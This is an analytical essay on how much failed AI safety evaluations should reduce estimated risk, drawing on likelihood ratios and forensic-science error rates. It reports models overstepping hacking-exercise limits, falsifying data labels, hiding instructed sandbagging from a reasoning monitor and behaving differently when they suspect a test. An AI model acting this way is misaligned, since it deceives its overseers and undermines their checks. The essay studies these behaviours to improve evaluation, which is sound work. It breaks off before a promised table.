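# How much a failed search for dangerous capabilities or deception in an AI model should lower the estimated risk

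## What a null result is and why deployment decisions rest on it

Before they release a new AI model, developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test it for abilities and behaviour that could lead to severe harm. Often the tests produce a null result, meaning they do not detect the capability or behaviour in question. Developers cite null results when they explain why a model needs no further safeguards, so it matters how far such a result should lower the estimated risk. Forensic scientists face the same problem when a search for blood, fibres or DNA finds nothing, and much of their approach also applies to AI testing.

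There are two kinds of test. The first, a dangerous-capability evaluation, measures whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. Testers cannot safely test the harm itself, so they use stand-ins called proxy tasks. *Safety Cases* (2024), an early and detailed treatment of how a developer might argue that an AI system is safe, gives the harmless example of testing whether a model can use a web browser to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online jobs. The worry is that a model could earn its own money and copy itself across the internet. A model that cannot set up the account is presumably some way from doing that.

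A deception evaluation tests whether a model misleads, schemes or hides its aims, and the term also covers detectors meant to reveal such behavior. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model in September, describes a simple evaluation. OpenAI gives the model a task that would normally need a web search while the search tool is unavailable, then counts how often the model fails to disclose this in its final answer. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed about ten times as often as Astra.

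Finding no dangerous capabilities in a model gives no reassurance about deception, and vice versa. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington research institute, points out that a model can obediently help a malicious user, and that a model can break rules without being dangerous.

### From finding nothing to releasing the model

The inability argument, which connects a failed search to a release, is that the model cannot cause the harm even with every safeguard removed. It is usually part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. AI developers borrowed safety cases from industries such as nuclear energy and aviation.

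*Safety Cases* explains the inability argument with the example of a diamond that a robber might steal. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet (inability), because the robber is in jail (control), or because this particular robber does not steal (trustworthiness). A null result from a capability evaluation is evidence of inability, while one from a deception evaluation is evidence of trustworthiness. Trustworthiness is harder to establish, since Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, judge current methods for showing it "largely insufficient".

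Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out the inability argument for cyberattacks. They start with a risk model that names an attacker, a route to harm and a target. For example, a technical non-expert might use the AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. From this they derive proxy tasks, mostly capture-the-flag exercises, in which the contestant breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string. They then test the model on those tasks in several set-ups. If it cannot raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, they conclude that this route poses no unacceptable risk. They deliberately choose the easiest risk models because a system that cannot enable basic attacks is unlikely to enable sophisticated ones.

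Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers largely relied on arguments of this sort, whether or not they said so. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes such arguments as "core to safety cases so far". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a full safety case of this kind, which sets capability red lines and presents evidence that the system crosses none of them, but adds that such a case might be neither sufficient nor sound.

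Models have since crossed some of the lower capability thresholds, and developers now rely on null results at the next threshold up. OpenAI's risk framework has a High threshold and, above it, a Critical one, each with its own safeguards. For biology, OpenAI ran four evaluations of Astra at the High level. Three exceeded the company's indicative thresholds, and it applied the High safeguards. None of the four further evaluations at the Critical level exceeded the threshold, and OpenAI concluded that it need not treat the model as Critical in biology. Anthropic also reported a below-threshold finding in the system card for Claude Opus 5, which it judged "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers.

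OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) contains the simplest example of a conclusion based on a null result. OpenAI tried "to rule out" the Critical level in cybersecurity by having GPT-5.6 Sol look for and exploit weaknesses in widely used, well-defended software, with a large computing budget. The model produced no working exploit of critical severity in the standard configurations. OpenAI then extended the conclusion to two smaller models in the family because they did worse than Sol on other cyber tests.

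### Why a failure proves less than a success

If a model opens a Mechanical Turk account during a test, the test shows that it can do so. If it fails, the cause may be a missing ability, a clumsy prompt, a broken tool or a refusal. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, because more training, better tools or a new way of interacting with the model could turn a failure into a success.

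Both of OpenAI's system cards describe evaluations as a lower bound on potential capabilities, and the July card does so in the same chapter in which it rules out the Critical level. A lower bound can't rule out a higher level of capability, so that conclusion is justified only if it rests on something besides the failed attempts.

The details of the July test make the gap look rather narrow. In OpenAI's most open-ended cyber evaluation, Sol ran research campaigns lasting several days and achieved some of the building blocks of an exploit, including partial control over a target program's memory, but did not combine them into a full attack. Barnett and Thiergart warn about this pattern, in which a system partly competent at the components of a dangerous task might pick up the rest while working on it, and testers can hardly predict whether it will. Eight weeks later, OpenAI announced that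 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Astra is a different and stronger model, so its result does not show that the July tests missed anything in Sol.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that failed evaluations are not, on their own, strong evidence that a capability is absent. But a failed evaluation can be good evidence if the test resembled the threat, the model did not deliberately underperform, the testers got its best performance, and they ran enough trials.

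Goemans and colleagues' template includes the side-claim that the test exercises resemble the real skill. This assumption supports the step from "the model fails these exercises" to "the model is poor at finding vulnerabilities", and they expect developers to back it with expert opinion or with experiments that compare the proxy to the real skill. Two tests of Astra show how much resemblance can matter. Both looked for a model overstepping the limits of a hacking exercise. In OpenAI's test, which placed a decoy target outside the assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoy in 55.4 percent of runs at maximum effort and Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulation in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious steps outside the exercise, such as attacks on open-source software projects, in 60 of 499 samples when its instructions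 did not mention the internet. The institute cautions that Astra often suspected a simulation and might act differently in a real setting. Still, OpenAI's result alone would have given the wrong idea of how Astra behaves in tests of this kind. OpenAI warns against reading that result as proof that Astra respects every boundary.

It is hard to tell whether a model tried its best on a test. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal scores as a wrong answer. On a 60-question test of hands-on biological knowledge, Astra scored 63 percent against an expert baseline of 80 percent, which would ordinarily count as a null result. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, which gives a deliberately high estimate, the score rose to 90 percent, above the expert baseline. Refusals are visible, but sandbagging, the deliberate underperformance of a model on a test, may not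 be. When OpenAI instructed Astra to answer questions wrongly and conceal it, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberately wrong answers. The experiment shows that Astra can conceal sandbagging when instructed to, but it is no evidence that Astra sandbags unprompted.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance, through prompting, tools, computing time and further training. *Safety Cases* sets a demanding standard, in which testers train the model on human demonstrations of the task it failed and it still fails. Even then, the training may not have worked, or the demonstrations may have taught a method that does not suit the model. How good the elicitation has to be depends on the threat. Barnett and Thiergart observe that for misuse by humans, testers need only get more out of the model than an attacker could, which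 is feasible against amateurs but much less so against states. A misaligned system acting on its own behalf, however, might use abilities that no human tester had brought out.

The number of trials matters because some behaviour is rare. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. If Apollo had stopped at 100 runs, it would most likely have seen no falsification.

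*Safety Cases* adds two conditions about what happens after the test. The testers must be about as inventive as the model's users at finding ways to cause harm, and the model must stay incapable while it is in use, even if it learns or someone modifies it. By working harder, testers can make the test more like real use and run more trials, but they cannot tell from the result whether the model tried or whether someone cleverer would have got more out of it.

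### Null, inconclusive and missing results

The absence of a reported danger can also mean that nobody looked. Forensic scientists distinguish negative evidence from missing evidence. *When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of absence?* (Thompson and Scurich, 2018) defines negative evidence as "the failure to find a trace after looking for it". *Evaluating Negative Forensic Evidence* gives the example of a toxicology test that finds no drugs. Evidence is missing when the scientist never searched, or did not report what the search found.

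*More on the question 'When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of absence?'* (Taroni, Bozza and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the terms with a lawsuit over a car crash. The defendant, who drives a red car, points out that the plaintiff has produced no evidence of paint traces, red or otherwise, on the plaintiff's car. This supports the defendant if an examiner checked the car and found no traces, but if nobody examined it, the court has learned nothing about paint.

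System cards contain both null results, which are negative evidence, and tests that were never run, for which evidence is missing. The UK institute disclosed that it could not complete its tests of whether Astra, working as an agent, would evade monitoring systems. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 on 34 of the 40 challenges in one cyber benchmark because of technical trouble setting up the benchmark, so the other six don't count as failures by the model.

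An inconclusive result falls between the two. It comes from a test whose outcome would have been much the same whether or not the danger was there. Taroni and colleagues give the example of a man accused of an assault, on whose T-shirt the laboratory finds no trace of the victim's DNA. That would normally count in his favour, but it has no evidential value if he changed his shirt straight after the alleged attack. Apollo judged its own results on Astra similarly. It had three days with the model and saw low rates of misbehaviour, but at the highest effort setting Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in about half of the samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

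### A smoke alarm that stays silent

The difference between a null result and an inconclusive one is a matter of degree. It depends on how likely the test was to detect a dangerous capability or deception if there was any to find. A few terms from probability make this precise, and a smoke alarm can illustrate them.

The alarm's *sensitivity* is the probability that it sounds when there is a fire. Its *specificity* is the probability that it stays silent when there is none. An alarm that goes off at burnt toast has poor specificity. For an AI evaluation, sensitivity is the probability that the test finds the dangerous capability or behaviour in a model that has it, and specificity is the probability that it finds nothing in a model that does not.

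The *odds* of something are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. If a house catches fire on one night in a thousand, the odds of a fire tonight are 1 to 999. Those are the prior odds, before anyone listens for the alarm. The posterior odds are the odds after the householder notices that the alarm is silent.

The *likelihood ratio* determines how much an alarm's silence should lower the estimated probability of a fire. It is the probability of silence if there is a fire, divided by the probability of silence if there is none. A good alarm is hardly ever silent during a fire, so its ratio is far below 1 and its silence is strong evidence that there is no fire. An alarm with a dead battery is silent either way, so its ratio is 1 and its silence should not change the estimate. A working alarm far from the kitchen falls somewhere in between, as does a capability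 test that only loosely resembles the threat. For an AI model, the ratio is the probability of the null result if the model is dangerous, divided by the probability of the same result if it is not.

Mortera and Dawid (2008), in *Probability and evidence*, note that jurors may reasonably hold different prior odds, and that courts therefore often have forensic experts report a likelihood ratio and leave the prior odds to others. The same division of labour would suit AI testing. The people who ran the test are best placed to judge how often it would miss a dangerous model, and they can do so without deciding how dangerous the model seemed beforehand.

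## The likelihood ratio of finding nothing

After a null result, there are two possibilities. The model may be dangerous and the test missed it, which has probability prior × (1 − sensitivity). Or the model may be harmless and the test correctly found nothing, which has probability (1 − prior) × specificity. Dividing the probability of a miss by the probability of a correct pass gives the posterior odds. They equal the prior odds, prior / (1 − prior), multiplied by

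likelihood ratio of a null result = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

For example, suppose a test detects 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones. The ratio is 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.105, so a null result divides the odds of danger by about 9.5.

The ratio is below 1 whenever the test is more likely to flag a dangerous model than a harmless one. Temple Law School likewise writes, in its summary of the jury study *Evaluating Negative Forensic Evidence*, that a failed search is evidence of absence to the extent that detection is more probable than a false positive.

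A high detection rate is therefore not enough to make a failed search strong evidence of safety. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the formula to red teaming, in which testers attack a model to make it produce harmful output. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones, so a failed campaign has a ratio of 0.10 / 0.90, or 0.11. If the success rate against acceptable models is 85 percent instead, the ratio is 0.10 / 0.15, or 0.67. Five independent failures of the second campaign have a combined ratio of about 0.13, so together they are slightly weaker evidence than one failure of the first.

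The formula also explains why a model's failure on a test is usually weaker evidence than its success. When the test finds something, the likelihood ratio is sensitivity / (1 − specificity). If a test detects only 5 percent of dangerous models but flags just one harmless model in 2,000, a positive result multiplies the odds of danger by 100, while a null result multiplies them by about 0.95.

### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

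People often dismiss a failed search by saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Thompson and Scurich warn in *When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of absence?* that this reasoning can mislead in forensic science. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) quotes Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, using the same reasoning after United Nations inspectors failed to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

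Stephens proves that the adage "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false under three conditions: the searcher is not already certain that the thing exists, the evidence is more likely to turn up if the thing exists than if it does not, and the searcher takes into account everything known about how the evidence arises. If finding the evidence is more probable when the thing exists, then failing to find it is less probable when the thing exists, because the probabilities of finding and not finding it add up to 1 in either case. The likelihood ratio of the failed search is therefore below 1, and the odds that the thing exists fall for any prior other than 0 or 1.

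Stephens gives the example of a cabin in the snow. Finding no bear tracks outside is evidence that no bear has visited. But if a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks is staying at the cabin, the snow would be clear whether or not a bear had come, so the missing tracks are no evidence either way.

Stephens suggests that the adage stays popular partly because it is correct in deductive logic, since a failed search does not *prove* that something is absent. Statistical practice may also contribute, because a badly designed drug trial can easily miss a real difference between the drug and a placebo. Such a trial has low sensitivity, which pushes the ratio towards 1. Stephens also notes that the proof gives only the direction of the change, not its size. Ratios of 0.99 and 0.01 both refute the adage, but only a ratio as small as 0.01 should change anyone's mind about releasing a model.

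### Whose T-shirt the laboratory searched

Taroni and colleagues calculate the ratio for several versions of one assault case. In the first, the prosecution alleges that Mr Smith attacked Ms Johnson, who spat several times on his face and T-shirt. Police arrested him 20 minutes later, wearing the same T-shirt, and he says he has never met her. The laboratory finds only his own DNA on the T-shirt.

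If Ms Johnson did spit on Mr Smith, a clean shirt means that her DNA failed to transfer or the laboratory failed to recover it, which has probability *t*. The shirt must also have carried no stray DNA from anyone else, which has probability *b*. If the two never met, a clean shirt requires only the absence of stray DNA, which again has probability *b*. The likelihood ratio is therefore *t* × *b* / *b*, or *t*. For example, if transfer or recovery fails one time in ten, the clean shirt divides the odds against Mr Smith by ten.

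In the second version, everyone agrees that the attacker spat on Ms Johnson, but Mr Smith says that the attacker was someone else. The laboratory searches her shirt and finds only her DNA. Whether Mr Smith or a stranger spat on her, the attacker's DNA failed to show up. If that failure is equally likely in both cases, the likelihood ratio is *t* × *b* / (*t* × *b*), or 1, so the result favours neither account.

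A stranger's DNA on Mr Smith's shirt would still give a ratio of *t*, because stray DNA is as likely to be there under either account. On Ms Johnson's shirt, it would shift the ratio in Mr Smith's favour, because it might have come from the real attacker. If transfer or recovery fails one time in ten and one shirt in five carries stray DNA, the ratio is 0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.03.

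If Mr Smith had changed his shirt, the search would be inconclusive, with a likelihood ratio of 1. Testers would make the same kind of mistake if they measured a model's hacking skill while a filter blocked every hacking request, because a skilled model and an unskilled one would both fail. Ms Johnson's shirt is more like a test meant to distinguish a harmless model from one that behaves well whenever it suspects a test, since we would expect both models to pass.

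A likelihood ratio of 1 guarantees that evidence is neutral only when one hypothesis is the exact negation of the other, as Fenton, Berger and colleagues point out in *When ‘neutral’ evidence still has probative value*. Suppose that in the second version it were also possible that nobody spat on Ms Johnson, and that the priors were 40 percent for Mr Smith, 40 percent for a stranger and 20 percent for nobody, with *t* at 0.1. A clean shirt would lower the probability that Mr Smith spat on her from 40 to about 14 percent, although the ratio between him and the stranger would still be 1. "Dangerous" and "not dangerous" are exact negations, so a ratio of 1 for that pair does mean no change.

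### A model with a 20 percent prior

Suppose a developer thinks, before testing, that a model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. The prior odds are 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. Suppose also that the test never flags a harmless model, so its specificity is 1 and the likelihood ratio of a null result equals the miss rate. If the test's sensitivity is 90 percent, the miss rate is 0.10, and a null result lowers the odds to 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025. This is a probability of 0.025 / 1.025, or about 2.4 percent.

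The same result follows from counting. Of 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous and 800 are harmless. The test misses 20 of the dangerous ones and passes all the harmless ones, so 20 of the 820 models that pass are dangerous.

The table gives the probability of danger that remains after one null result, for different sensitivities and priors.

| Sensitivity | Likelihood ratio | From a 5% prior | From a 20% prior | From a 50% prior |
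|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 2.6% | 11% | 33% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.5% | 2.4% | 9% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.05% | 0.25% | 1% |

Raising sensitivity from 90 to 99 percent cuts the miss rate, and so the remaining risk, by a factor of about ten. A developer who believes that a test catches 99 percent of dangerous models when it really catches 90 percent will therefore underestimate the remaining risk about tenfold. Moderate errors about specificity matter much less. If the test with 90 percent sensitivity wrongly flagged a fifth of harmless models, the risk remaining after a null result would be 3.0 percent instead of 2.4 percent.

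### When the test itself may be blind

In practice, testers do not know a test's sensitivity exactly. The most serious possibility is that the test cannot detect this danger at all. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of that, and that otherwise the test catches 95 percent of dangerous models. A dangerous model then passes with probability 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.335. One null result lowers the 20 percent prior to about 7.7 percent. If the testers had been sure that the test worked, the same result would have lowered the prior to about 1.2 percent.

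Repeating the test barely lowers the estimated risk, because a blind test misses a dangerous model every time. Even if a working test's misses are independent of each other, the probability that a dangerous model passes twice is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05², or about 0.302, which leaves a risk of 7.0 percent. After *n* null results the likelihood ratio is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05ⁿ. This never falls below 0.30, so the risk stays at about 7 percent no matter how many times testers repeat the test.

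Multiplying the ratios as if the tests were independent would give a very different estimate. The risk would appear to be 0.1 percent after five null results and less than one in 200,000 after ten.

Multiplying the ratios gives the wrong answer because the first result changes the probability of the second. Of the dangerous models that pass once, about 90 percent pass because the test is blind (0.30 / 0.335), and all of those will pass again. The second null result therefore has a ratio of about 0.90, not 0.335. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) recommends evaluating related evidence jointly to avoid counting the same information twice. For two null results, the joint ratio is the probability that a dangerous model passes both tests, divided by the probability that a harmless model passes both.

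Running a different kind of test is more useful than repeating the same one. If a second test had the same figures but an entirely separate blind spot, testers could multiply the two likelihood ratios, and two null results would leave a risk of about 2.7 percent. Testers could also check whether the first test works. If they reduced the chance of a blind spot from 30 to 5 percent, a single null result would leave a risk of about 2.4 percent. Repetition alone could bring a 20 percent prior below 1 percent only if the chance of a shared blind spot were under about 4 percent.

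### Too many clean results

A failure that affects all the results at once, even a rare one, can limit how much their agreement shows. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) calculates this effect for police identity parades. It uses experimental figures in which a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time and an innocent one about 13 percent of the time. If 1 percent of parades are biased, so that every witness has a 90 percent chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not, then no number of unanimous witnesses can raise even odds of guilt to 95 percent certainty. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three, because agreement among that many is itself a sign of bias.

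Gunn and colleagues also analysed how cryptographic software checks whether a large number is prime. The software looks repeatedly for proof that the number is not prime, and the more often it fails to find any, the more confident the user can be that the number is prime. After allowing for a small rate of computer errors, the researchers found that some standard analyses underestimate the chance of a wrong answer by a factor of up to 2⁸⁰.

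An AI test that sometimes raises false alarms can produce the same reversal as the identity parade. Suppose the test from the last example, when it works, also flags a harmless model in one run out of ten, independently each time. The estimated risk is about 8 percent after two null results, but it rises to 12 percent after ten and 16 percent after twenty, close to the original 20. A working test would very probably have flagged even a harmless model at least once in twenty runs. The clean record therefore suggests that the test does not work, in which case its results give no information about the model.

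Shared blind spots are a practical concern in AI testing. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a safety case with a list of possible weaknesses. One is that two separate claims about a model's inability rest on the same method of proxy evaluation rather than on independent evaluations. If that method is flawed, both claims may fail. Another is that the tests of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, may measure something else and include no safeguards against sandbagging.

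The same caution applies to the four evaluations in which OpenAI's Astra stayed below the Critical threshold for biology. If a shared problem, such as poor elicitation, lowered all four scores, the four null results together would be only slightly stronger evidence of low risk than one.

Evaluators can also easily count too many trials. In Kaur's example, an expert who tries a hundred attacks on a model, choosing each based on how the last one went, has run only one trial. A second independent trial would need a different operator or random seed, with nothing carried over from the first. Kaur adds that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, that strategy limits the information from all the tests combined, however many there are.

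### Objections from the courtroom

Lawyers and statisticians have raised several objections to using likelihood ratios in court, and most also apply to AI testing. One is that the prior is subjective. Mackor, in *Bayesian modelling of criminal cases as a whole*, observes that criminal courts usually have no reliable statistics for setting prior odds. AI developers have much the same problem, since nobody has a large sample of advanced models already sorted into dangerous and harmless.

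Bozza, Taroni and Aitken (2026), in *In Defence of Subjectivity*, reply that a probability describes what a person knows, not a property of the world that statistics could reveal. A judge who gives a hypothesis a probability of 10 percent considers it as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn with 10 red balls and 90 white ones. Once the judge has stated the number, others can challenge it or try a range of priors to see whether the decision changes. Bozza and colleagues note that with strong DNA evidence, the conclusion may be the same whether the prior odds were 1 to 2 or 1 to 1,000,000.

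This reply works less well for null results, which are rarely such strong evidence. The blind spot results in a likelihood ratio of 0.30, which lowers a 5 percent prior to 1.6 percent and a 50 percent prior to 23 percent. Two people who start from these priors could therefore agree completely about the test and still disagree about whether to release the model.

Another objection is that the hypotheses are vague. "Dangerous" covers many kinds of model, and the miss rate may differ for each. Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, point out that calculating the ratio then requires judging how likely each scenario is. Suppose a test catches 95 percent of models that misbehave openly but only 5 percent of those that hide it. If a fifth of dangerous models hide their misbehaviour, the ratio is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.23. If half of them do, the ratio is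 0.50.

This limits how far testers can report the ratio and leave judgements about the model to others. Biedermann, Champod and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of Forensic DNA Traces When Propositions of Interest Relate to Activities*, accept that experts often do not know exactly what happened. They recommend listing the possible states, weighting them by probability, and checking which ones make a large difference to the answer, so that experts can concentrate on learning more about those. For an AI test, that might mean reporting separate miss rates for open and hidden misbehaviour so that readers can apply their own weights. Forensic guidelines described in *DNA Transfer in Forensic Science* also advise setting the hypotheses before the result is known, where possible. Otherwise a developer could later redefine "dangerous" to cover only what the test was good at finding.

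Some critics would use likelihood ratios only when there is plenty of data. In *R v T*, the English Court of Appeal limited their use in evaluating evidence to cases with "a firm statistical base". *The likelihood ratio framework and forensic evidence in court* responds that the framework is a matter of logic and does not itself depend on databases. Biedermann and colleagues add that if an expert refuses to estimate a probability, the court will probably make its own estimate with less knowledge. Readers of a system card are in the court's position when the developer reports a null result without reporting the search's sensitivity. They still have to decide how much the result means, and a rough estimate from the testers would serve them better than their own guess.

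Lund and Iyer also object to one person using another's ratio. In their view, Bayesian theory is a rule for individuals to update their own beliefs and does not require a juror to adopt an expert's number. Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018) respond in a commentary with the same title, *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, using an argument by the statistician I. J. Good. The argument assumes that the value of evidence depends only on its probability under each hypothesis. Adding an irrelevant fact, such as the result of a coin toss, halves both probabilities but should not change the value of the evidence. The same must hold for an irrelevant fact of any probability, so the value can depend only on the ratio of the two probabilities.

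Good's argument is a strong reason to use a likelihood ratio, but a juror cannot use it to judge whether the expert's probabilities are right. Lund and Iyer therefore want experts to show how much the ratio changes under different reasonable assumptions. In the example of the possibly blind test, if the chance of blindness could be anywhere from 10 to 50 percent, the risk after one null result is between 3.5 and 11.6 percent.

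Forensic statisticians disagree about whether to report such ranges. Taroni, Bozza and colleagues, in *Dismissal of the illusion of uncertainty*, argue for a single number, because a probability already expresses the expert's uncertainty and it is a mistake to put an interval around it. Taylor and Balding, in *How can courts take into account the uncertainty in a likelihood ratio?*, also argue against presenting a separate measure of uncertainty alongside the ratio. But *Uncertainty and LR* (2016) argues that a single number deprives courts of information they need to judge how reliable the evidence is.

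For one null result, knowing the test's average sensitivity is enough. A test with a 30 percent chance of being blind and 95 percent sensitivity otherwise gives the same ratio, 0.335, as a test known to catch 66.5 percent of dangerous models. But the two tests give different results when repeated. If the misses are independent, a second null result from the test with known sensitivity lowers the risk from 7.7 to 2.7 percent, while one from the possibly blind test lowers it only to 7.0 percent. Anyone deciding whether more testing is worthwhile therefore needs to know the chance that the test is blind, as well as its average sensitivity.

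## How non-matches have been misread in forensic science

To calculate the likelihood ratio of a null result, testers need to know how often the search misses something that is present. Forensic scientists have had decades to measure this miss rate for their own methods, but they have often neglected or misread it. The best-documented mistakes come from comparing fired ammunition.

A gun leaves marks on the bullets and cartridge cases it fires. Examiners use a microscope to compare an item from the crime scene with one test-fired from the suspect's gun, and reach one of three verdicts. *Identification* means that the same gun fired both, *elimination* means that different guns did, and *inconclusive* means that the examiner cannot tell from the marks. An elimination is the closest equivalent of a null result, because the examiner looked for a match and reports that there is none. It is a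 false negative if the suspect's gun did fire the crime-scene item.

### Eliminations that nobody checks

*The Neglected Error* (Cuellar, 2025) reviewed 28 studies of how accurately examiners compare fired ammunition. Only about 45 percent reported both the false positive and the false negative rate. Roughly 20 percent did not separate the two kinds of error, and the other 35 percent or so either had no errors or did not report them. Cuellar illustrates the problem with the extreme case of an examiner who concludes that every pair of bullets came from different guns, and who would therefore have a false positive rate of zero but be useless.

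Measured false-negative rates vary a good deal. For *A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons* (2014), Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues at the Ames Laboratory in Iowa had 218 examiners make 15 comparisons each, five of them matches and ten non-matches. All the cartridge cases came from 25 new pistols of a single model. The examiners wrongly concluded that the cases came from different guns in 4 of the 1,090 matches, or 0.367 percent. They made the opposite error more often, wrongly concluding that the cases came from the same gun in 22 of the 2,178 non-matches, or about 1 percent.

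A later study by the same laboratory and the FBI found the opposite, with false negatives (wrong eliminations) more common than false positives. *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons* (Chumbley, Morris and colleagues, 2021) tested 173 examiners on guns and ammunition chosen for producing difficult marks. It estimated false negative rates of 2.87 percent for bullets and 1.87 percent for cartridge cases, against false positive rates of 0.656 and 0.933 percent. The false negative rates were about eight times (bullets) and five times (cartridge cases) the rate in the 2014 study. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery and colleagues, 2011) found the same imbalance in fingerprint work, where wrong exclusions far outnumbered wrong matches.

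Chumbley and colleagues suggest that their rates may be an upper bound for ordinary casework, which they expect to be easier. Baldwin and colleagues also call their rate an upper limit, because some of the four wrong eliminations may have resulted from poor marks left by the gun rather than examiner error. About 2.3 percent of their reference cartridge cases were too poorly marked to use. The cause of a wrong elimination matters for assessing an examiner's skill, but not for a court deciding how far to trust an elimination, since either a faint mark or a careless examiner can cause a missed match.

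Error rates also differ widely between examiners, which an average doesn't show. One examiner made two of the four wrong eliminations in the 2014 study, and 215 of the 218 examiners made none. In the later study, six examiners made 33 of the 112 errors of both kinds combined.

Examiners can rule out a gun when the items differ in *class characteristics*, features that the manufacturer designed, such as the size and shape of a part. Cuellar accepts that clear cases of this kind probably cause few errors, but found signs that examiners disagree about what the class characteristics are. In the published version of the Ames and FBI study, examiners reportedly based a third of their eliminations on class differences, although the researchers had included no pairs that differed in class. Another study included an item designed to be eliminated by class, and 29 of 67 participants did not eliminate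 it. In a commercial proficiency test, 80 examiners cited class differences to justify an elimination, while 56 wrote that the class characteristics were the same and only the finer marks differed.

Cuellar traces the neglect of false negatives partly to the law's preference for letting ten guilty people escape over convicting one innocent person. In *United States v. Mitchell*, a 2004 fingerprint case, the judges said that false positives were the errors that mattered. Even the official reports most critical of forensic science paid less attention to false negatives. The 2016 report by the US president's science advisers acknowledged that false negatives can contribute to wrongful convictions, but its table of firearm studies listed only false positives. A 2009 report by the National Academy of Sciences called bite-mark comparison inherently weak but said it was "reasonable to assume" that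 the method could sometimes reliably exclude a suspect.

An AI developer would make the same mistake if it measured how often its evaluations flag harmless models but assumed that a model that passes is safe.

### What to do with "inconclusive"

Error rates also depend on how researchers count the comparisons that examiners decline to decide. Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, gave 228 examiners 1,811 comparisons, using pistols that had been in general circulation. Only six of the 1,429 definite verdicts were wrong, and one of those was a wrong elimination. If inconclusive verdicts are left out, examiners correctly eliminated 99.1 percent of the non-matches. But they called 323 of the 900 non-matches inconclusive, and including those lowers the share to 63.5 percent. The share of matches that they correctly identified falls much less,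 from 99.9 to 93.4 percent.

Part of the reason is that some laboratories forbid eliminations based on the finer marks alone, because two items from one gun can look different if the gun has worn or debris got in the way. In the study by Guyll and colleagues, 18 percent of examiners never eliminated anything. In the 2014 Ames study, 45 of the 218 examiners called all ten of their non-matches inconclusive, while 96 called none inconclusive. They were all judging the same kinds of cartridge cases, so the verdict depended heavily on the examiner.

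Baldwin et al. and Chumbley et al. included inconclusive verdicts in the total but did not count them as errors. Scurich and Dror (2020) object that this in effect counts them as correct and artificially lowers the error rate. In the later Ames study, examiners eliminated 41 of the 1,405 matching bullet sets and called 288 inconclusive. Counting only the eliminations as errors gives an error rate of 2.9 percent for the matching sets, but examiners failed to identify 23.4 percent of them.

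Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, found that, with minor exceptions, the 28 studies they reviewed either ignored inconclusive verdicts or essentially treated them as correct. They also criticised the studies for small and unrepresentative samples, invalid margins of error and poor handling of missing answers. They concluded that the error rates of firearm examiners remain unknown.

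There is a reasonable case for not counting inconclusive verdicts as errors. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022), written by people who work at or with Houston's city crime laboratory, the Houston Forensic Science Center, argues that examiners forced to choose between a match and a non-match might make more mistakes. It compares an inconclusive verdict to the detection limit in toxicology, below which an instrument cannot measure a drug. Cuellar responds in *Rifling Through the Evidence*, a 2026 article in the online science magazine Undark, that a student who wrote "inconclusive" in an exam would get no credit for it.

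Readers can avoid this dispute if researchers report how often examiners gave each verdict for matches and for non-matches. They can then calculate the likelihood ratio of any verdict without deciding which verdicts were errors. For an elimination, the ratio is the share of matches that examiners eliminated divided by the share of non-matches that they eliminated. The table applies this calculation to the raw counts from the two Ames studies. Chumbley and colleagues' headline rates differ slightly from the raw ones because they allow for differences between examiners. The last column gives the probability, after the verdict, that the gun fired the item, assuming it was 50 percent before the comparison.

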